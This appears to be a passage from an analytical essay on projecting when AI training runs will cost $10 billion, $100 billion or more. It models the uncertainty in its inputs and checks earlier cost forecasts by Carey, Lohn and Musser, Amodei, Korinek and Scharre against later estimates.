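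The 25% chance of never crossing comes almost entirely from the assumption that one draw in four has a ceiling. If one in ten did, the chance would be 10%. Data on past training costs can't settle what share of draws should have a ceiling, so that share belongs in the list of inputs, where readers can replace it with their own.

Uncertainty about the starting cost accounts for roughly two-thirds of the spread in the sampled dates for the $10 billion run, and uncertainty about k accounts for less than a fifth. For the $100 billion run, k accounts for more than half and the starting cost for under a third. T0 contributes about 15% in both cases. These shares leave the ceiling aside and measure spread by the variance of the logarithm of the waiting time.

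This differs from Scharre's finding that uncertainty about the growth rate soon outweighs uncertainty about the starting cost. Scharre projected from GPT-4, whose cost was known to within a factor of two, to a $10 billion run more than seven doublings away. That target is now about four doublings away, and the cost of current runs is known only to within a factor of three. Finding out what the largest runs of 2026 cost would improve the projected date of the $10 billion run most.

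### Inputs that move together

The sample above draws each input independently, which isn't quite right, because a higher cost for the largest run at the start of 2026 implies that costs grew faster before then. GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost about $40 million to train. Reaching $500 million by January 2026 would require costs to double every 9.2 months, and reaching $1.5 billion would require them to double every 6.4 months.

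High starting costs therefore tend to go with short doubling periods, and both make the crossing earlier. With a k of 2, a $500 million start and a 9.2-month doubling period put the $100 billion run in 2037, while a $1.5 billion start and 6.4 months put it in 2031. Drawing the two values independently pairs high starting costs with slow growth too often, which makes the range of dates too narrow. A better method is to draw the starting cost first, calculate the doubling period it implies, and add a random error for the uncertainty in GPT-4's cost and in how well two models represent the trend.

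The rate of lengthening may also be linked to T0. If budgets slow cost growth so that run costs double every 25 months by 2035, k has to be 2.1 if costs double every 6 months today, and 1.7 if they double every 10. This link works in the opposite direction and narrows the range slightly. An analyst who believes in it should sample the doubling period expected in 2035 and calculate k from that, because budget growth is easier to judge than k.

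### Reporting the result

A single probability distribution doesn't show which parts come from data and which from judgement. Epoch AI handles this well in a projection of how many AI models will exceed given levels of training compute. It presents conservative, median and aggressive scenarios, each with an 80% interval for uncertainty in the inputs they share, such as hardware price-performance and the length of training runs.

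The same layout suits training costs. Here k defines the scenario, and the interval covers only the starting cost and T0, using the distributions above and no ceiling:

| Scenario | Median date for $100 billion | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown (k = 0) | 2030 | 2029–2032 |
| Mild (k = 1) | 2032 | 2031–2035 |
| Moderate (k = 2) | 2035 | 2033–2040 |
| Strong (k = 3) | 2040 | 2035–2048 |

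A reader who thinks revenue will keep pace with costs can use the first row alone, which wouldn't be possible if the rows were combined into one figure. The intervals for no slowdown and a strong slowdown don't overlap, so an interval calculated for a single value of k leaves out much of the uncertainty.

In the text, it is better to give the probability of reaching a cost by a certain date than to give a date alone, and to round that probability, since the inputs are too uncertain to justify precise percentages. For the sample above, a fair summary would be: "In 2023 dollars, the amortised cost of the largest final training run has about an even chance of reaching $10 billion by 2030 and about a 60% chance of reaching $100 billion by 2040. These figures assume a run costing about $500 million at the start of 2026, costs that double every 6 to 10 months at first, a doubling period that lengthens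 by about two months a year, and a one-in-four chance that spending stalls before $100 billion."

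## Checking past projections against actual costs

Enough forecasts of training costs have reached their target dates to compare them with later estimates. The main reference points are the final training runs of GPT-4, which cost about $40 million, and Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimated the cost of Grok 4's run in two ways, as rented chip-hours and as depreciation plus electricity, and got a median of $490 million both times. No later model on Poleg's chart, which extends to July 2026, seems to have cost much more than Grok 4.

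### Two warnings that growth could not last

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long the compute in the largest AI experiments could keep doubling every 3.5 months, the pace OpenAI had just reported. The calculation has four inputs:

- Compute grows tenfold about every 0.97 years.
- The price of computation falls tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment grows tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.
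- The starting cost is $10 million, for AlphaGo Zero.
- A company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, and the US government $200 billion, or 1% of GDP.

Costs then reach the company limit after 3.7 to 4.6 years and the government limit after 4.9 to 6.0 years. Carey gives waiting times but no calendar dates. Scharre puts the company limit at 2021–2022 and the government limit at 2023–2024, which fits a count from the start of 2018. Counting from July 2018, when the post came out, moves the company limit to 2022–2023.

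Carey also makes a small error by using 0.97 as the number of tenfold increases per year, when it is the number of years per tenfold increase. Correcting this gives a tenfold rise every 1.05 to 1.28 years, which brings the dates forward by three to six months.

No run came close to either limit. The $10 million includes experiments, and Carey puts AlphaGo Zero's final run at about $3 million. At Carey's growth rates, a final run in mid-2022 would have cost between $2 billion and $10 billion, or 56 to 260 times as much as GPT-4's. A factor of five in that gap comes from the starting cost, since Epoch AI later estimated AlphaGo Zero's at $600,000, and the rest comes from the growth rate.

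But Carey offered these dates as upper bounds, to show, correctly, that the trend had to end within 3.5 to 10 years. (The ten-year figure assumes government funding and a hardware breakthrough that makes computation 1,000 times cheaper.) Carey contrasts this conclusion with that of OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who told a congressional hearing that he expected the trend to continue for another five years. If the trend had continued that long, it would have produced a run of about 2 × 10^28 FLOP by mid-2023, roughly 1,100 times GPT-4's compute.

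Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, repeated the exercise, assuming that compute doubles every 3.4 months. They priced compute at Google's rental rate for TPU v3 chips, about $450 per petaFLOPS-day (a day's work at 10^15 operations per second). They deliberately kept their cost estimates low by assuming that the chips always ran at full speed. This method puts the cost of training GPT-3 at $1.65 million, although they consider $4.6 million more accurate. The table compares their trend line with rough rental prices for real training runs.

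| Date | Cost on the trend line | Their comparison | Most expensive known run by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | National Ignition Facility | about $80 million (GPT-4) |
| May 2023 | $13 billion | Search for the Higgs boson | about $80 million (GPT-4) |
| October 2024 | about $450 billion | A year of the Apollo programme, as a share of GDP | under $500 million |
| June 2026 | over $20 trillion | US GDP | about $500 million (Grok 4) |

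The June 2026 date assumes that computation never gets cheaper. If compute per dollar doubles every four years, the projected cost passes GDP in November 2026. Doubling every two years delays the date to May 2027, only 11 months later than the original, because demand for compute on this trend doubles about seven times in the two years it takes the price to halve.

Lohn and Musser did not expect anyone to spend these sums. They argued that the trend would break within two or three years, and perhaps already had. Their figures suggest that it had. GPT-3 used about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days of compute in 2020, when the trend implied 20,000. AlphaGo Zero had used 1,860 in 2017, so the compute used in the largest of these runs had not quite doubled over a period when the trend implied nine doublings.

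Their view of what would follow has held up less well. They expected compute to keep growing, but thought progress would have to rely more on better algorithms and specialised applications than on scale. GPT-6 Astra has since used about 3,000 times as much compute as GPT-3. Forecasters can show that elevenfold yearly growth can't last without knowing whether it will slow to fivefold or to 20% a year.

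### Which cost Dario Amodei meant

Amodei's predictions were for dates only a year or two away. The main ones come from three interviews: Amodei and Midha (2023), in *Improving AI*; a conversation with the journalist Ezra Klein, reported by The Decoder; and Norges Bank Investment Management's *Dario Amodei CEO of Anthropic* (2024), a podcast from the manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund.

| Interview | Models at the time | Next generation | After that |
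|---|---|---|---|
| Midha, September 2023 | $100 million, within a factor of 2 | About $1 billion in 2024, from several developers | Several billion in 2025, perhaps $10 billion |
| Klein, April 2024 | $100 million, within a factor of 2 or 3 | Close to $1 billion, already in training | $5–10 billion in 2025 and 2026 |
| Norges Bank, June 2024 | $100 million | About $1 billion, already in training | $10 billion or $100 billion in 2025, 2026 or "maybe 2027" |

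In the June interview, the host asked whether a $10 billion model would come the next year, and Amodei answered that training of such models could start in 2025, which allows for a release in 2026. News reports were less clear about the dates. ITPro's *$100 billion to build an AI model?* opens with the claim that costs could reach $100 billion "over the next decade", but later correctly gives 2025 to 2027.

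Amodei never defines the cost, but his figure of $100 million for existing models rules out the purchase price of a cluster, since GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million to buy. His range of $50–200 million fits both the rental price of GPT-4's final run, about $80 million, and the full development cost, about $140–190 million. It is unclear from the interviews which of these he meant.

The forecasts of the rental price of a final run were too high. Epoch AI estimates that the final runs for all the models OpenAI released between April 2024 and March 2025 cost roughly $500 million in total, so none of them cost $1 billion. Grok 4 cost a tenth to a twentieth of the $5–10 billion forecast for 2025 and 2026.

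Amodei did better on development cost. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, so it could easily have spent $1 billion of that on one model. A $10 billion development cost in 2026 is also possible, since OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute that year.

The forecast looks most accurate when compared with the price of a whole cluster, which is not the measure he was using. Epoch AI puts the hardware in xAI's Colossus at over $7 billion in June 2025, in the middle of the $5–10 billion range. A consistent comparison also uses cluster prices for the starting point, and on that basis the $100 million for 2023 is too low by a factor of eight.

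In an earlier forecast, on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023, Amodei expected spending on the largest models to rise about a hundredfold, but he didn't say when. The record cost of a single training run has risen about twelvefold since GPT-4. But Anthropic's total compute spending was $433 million in 2023, according to Epoch AI, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At a yearly rate, the 2026 figure is 92 times the 2023 total.

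A $100 billion run could still happen by the end of 2027, though it looks very unlikely. It would cost two and a half times Anthropic's annual compute spending at its third-quarter rate. Amodei later said at the Council on Foreign Relations that developers were now getting to training costs of $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion, but this does not establish that anyone had started a $10 billion run.

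Costs that rise from $100 million in 2023 to $10 billion in 2025 double every 3.6 months. That is almost exactly the pace of compute growth that Amodei and Hernandez had reported for 2012 to 2018, and far faster than costs had been growing since. Amodei knew about plans that outsiders didn't, but he also had to raise money for his company. In the June interview, he said Anthropic had raised a little over $8 billion and was always interested in reaching the next level of scale.

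### A trillion-dollar run by 2030

Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, writes that trillion-dollar training runs may arrive by the end of the decade if current trends continue. According to a footnote, compute doubles every six months, so it grows 16-fold in two years, while chips become twice as efficient. Spending must therefore grow eightfold every two years, or 2.83x a year, which Korinek rounds to a tripling. The starting cost is "hundreds of millions of dollars", possibly soon more than a billion.

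From September 2024 to the end of 2030 is 6.3 years, enough for costs to grow about 700-fold.

| Cost in September 2024 | Cost at the end of 2030 | Year of the $1 trillion run |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $70 billion | 2033 |
| $300 million | $210 billion | 2032 |
| $1 billion | $700 billion | 2031 |

At the stated growth rate, training costs that start in the hundreds of millions of dollars don't reach $1 trillion by 2030. They reach it at the very end of 2030 only if they start at $1 billion and fully triple every year. Given its own inputs, the claim is therefore about one to three years too early.

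Meyer (2024), in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, reports a projection from the same year with nearly the same growth. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, projected that costs would roughly triple each year and gave a median of $140 billion for 2030, a seventh of Korinek's figure. Sevilla called this a naive extrapolation, not a considered forecast.

Projections that assumed training costs would triple every year were accurate at first. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, tripling gives $510 million for July 2025, very close to Grok 4's $490 million. For July 2026 it gives $1.5 billion, about three to four times the record on Poleg's chart. To reach $1 trillion by the end of 2030 from $500 million today, costs would have to grow 6.7x a year.

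### Scharre's two lines so far

Scharre's constant-rate projection for the start of 2026 is $1.5 billion in 2022 dollars, and the tapered projection is $720 million. If inflation averaged 3% a year, Grok 4 cost about $450 million in 2022 dollars, which is below both projections and closer to the tapered one.

The comparison depends on the projections' start date. Scharre dates GPT-4 to 2022 because its training finished that year, and the figures above count from the start of that year. Cost databases usually date models by their release, and OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Using release dates throughout makes both projections start 14 months later. The table shows the projections from each start date.

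| Date | Constant rate, from start of 2022 | Taper, from start of 2022 | Constant rate, from March 2023 | Taper, from March 2023 | Estimated record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $280 million | $220 million | $99 million | $95 million | $40 million (GPT-4) |
| July 2025 | $1.0 billion | $550 million | $370 million | $270 million | $450 million (Grok 4) |
| January 2026 | $1.5 billion | $720 million | $550 million | $370 million | $450 million (Grok 4) |
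| September 2026 | $2.8 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion | $550 million | $360 million to $1.2 billion (GPT-6 Astra) |

In July 2025, Grok 4 cost less than both projections if they start from one date and more than both if they start from the other. The fairest starting date is the end of GPT-4's training, which falls between those two dates.

The first of the two figures for GPT-6 Astra is the earlier estimate from GPT-4's cost per operation. The second is the $2.4 billion rental estimate, halved to convert it to an amortised cost. On Scharre's own timeline, one figure is slightly above the projection in which cost growth slows, and the other is about a third of that projection.

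The estimates for 2024 are also inconclusive. Mezha's *Training the Grok 4 AI cost $490 million* reports that Grok 4 cost nine times as much as Meta's Llama 3, which implies that Llama 3 cost about $54 million. That is far below both of Scharre's projections for 2024, but Llama 3 was not necessarily the most expensive run that year, and the two projections differ by only a quarter at that point.

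Comparing compute instead of cost avoids the uncertain chip prices, but the result still depends on the date from which growth is counted. For September 2026, Scharre's assumptions give 5.6 × 10^27 FLOP at a constant growth rate and 2.0 × 10^27 if growth tapers. GPT-6 Astra's estimated 9.4 × 10^26 is well below both. If growth is counted from GPT-4's release instead, the projections fall to 1.3 × 10^27 and 7.3 × 10^26, and GPT-6 Astra is between them.

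### When the data could tell the lines apart

Present evidence only weakly distinguishes the taper from the constant rate. Suppose a cost estimate has a 90% interval of a factor of three in either direction, and its errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A record of $450 million at the start of 2026 is then about four times as likely under the taper as under the constant rate if both start at the beginning of 2022, which is modest evidence for the taper. If they start in March 2023, which is also a reasonable date, the record is equally likely under both.

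The gap between the lines grows every year:

| Start of year | Constant rate | Taper | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1.5 billion | $720 million | 2.1 |
| 2027 | $3.6 billion | $1.2 billion | 3.0 |
| 2028 | $8.6 billion | $1.9 billion | 4.5 |
| 2029 | $20 billion | $2.9 billion | 6.9 |
| 2030 | $48 billion | $4.3 billion | 11 |

If cost estimates can be off by a factor of three in either direction, the ranges around the two lines overlap until the ratio between the lines passes nine, in the summer of 2029. If developers disclosed enough to reduce the error to a factor of two, the ranges would stop overlapping at a ratio of four, in the autumn of 2027. Estimates for several models would help less than fully independent estimates, because they often share the same assumptions about chip prices and utilisation.

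Some projections can be checked sooner, but they won't help distinguish steady growth from slowing growth. Epoch AI projected in 2024 that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if costs kept growing 2.4x a year. Scharre's projection, in which growth tapers, also passes $1 billion by 2027, so a run of that size would fit both.

Even in 2030, the data could rule out a constant doubling period of 9.7 months, but not constant growth in general. At 13.5 months, the slow end of Scharre's 95% interval, the constant-rate line gives $590 million for 2026 and $6.9 billion for 2030. The taper gives $720 million and $4.3 billion. Those two lines first differ by a factor of nine in about 2036. A low cost in 2030 might mean that growth has slowed, or that it was always slower than Scharre estimated. Only a visible fall in the growth rate within the period would distinguish the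 two explanations.

### Where the errors came from

Most of the large errors come from the growth rate the forecasts assumed. The cost of record-setting training runs grew about 2.4x a year from AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 to Grok 4 in July 2025, and the forecasts that assumed much faster growth had the largest errors.

| Forecast | Assumed cost growth per year | Figure to check | Later estimate |
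|---|---|---|---|
| Carey | 5–8x | $20 billion by 2022–2023 | $40 million |
| Lohn and Musser | 8–12x | $13 billion by May 2023 | $80 million (rental) |
| Amodei, September 2023 | up to 10x | perhaps $10 billion in 2025 | $490 million |
| Korinek | 2.8x | $1 trillion by 2030 | not yet due |
| Scharre, constant rate | 2.4x | $1.5 billion at the start of 2026 | $450 million |
| Scharre, taper | 2.4x, falling to 1.7x by 2026 | $720 million at the start of 2026 | $450 million |

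Carey's projection and Lohn and Musser's both used the growth rate from OpenAI's trend for 2012 to 2018, which did not last. A forecaster can guard against this by checking whether the latest models still fit the trend. GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend predicted, which was reason enough to treat the 3.4-month doubling period as out of date.

Mixed cost measures caused smaller errors, but they make forecasts hard to score. There is still no agreed standard for which costs to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, 2025) found only one earlier set of public guidelines, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Until there is a standard, a forecaster can remove most of the ambiguity by also giving the cost of a known model on the same measure, as in "$10 billion, where GPT-4 cost $40 million."

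Mistaken projections take longer to correct when developers keep the details of training runs secret. In March 2019, *On AI and Compute* extended the OpenAI trend and projected a run of 10^25 FLOP, costing about $700 million, by late 2019. It said there was no good data on whether recent projects were still on the trend. GPT-4 used twice that much compute in 2022, for about $40 million. Outsiders can often estimate compute more directly than cost, so a cost projection should also state the compute it implies to give readers a second figure to check.

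Finally, the record cost rises in jumps. AlphaGo Zero and GPT-4 were far above the trend of their time, and a projection that starts from such a model will often look too high for the next year or two, until another outlier arrives. Growth rates calculated from two records are just as unreliable. Colossus cost about 35 times as much as the most expensive supercomputer of three years earlier, a rise of 3.3x a year, while Epoch AI's trend for leading systems is 1.9x a year. It is safer to take the growth rate from a line fitted to many models and use the record only to set the starting cost. In years without a new record, the forecaster can check whether the ten largest runs are still getting more expensive.
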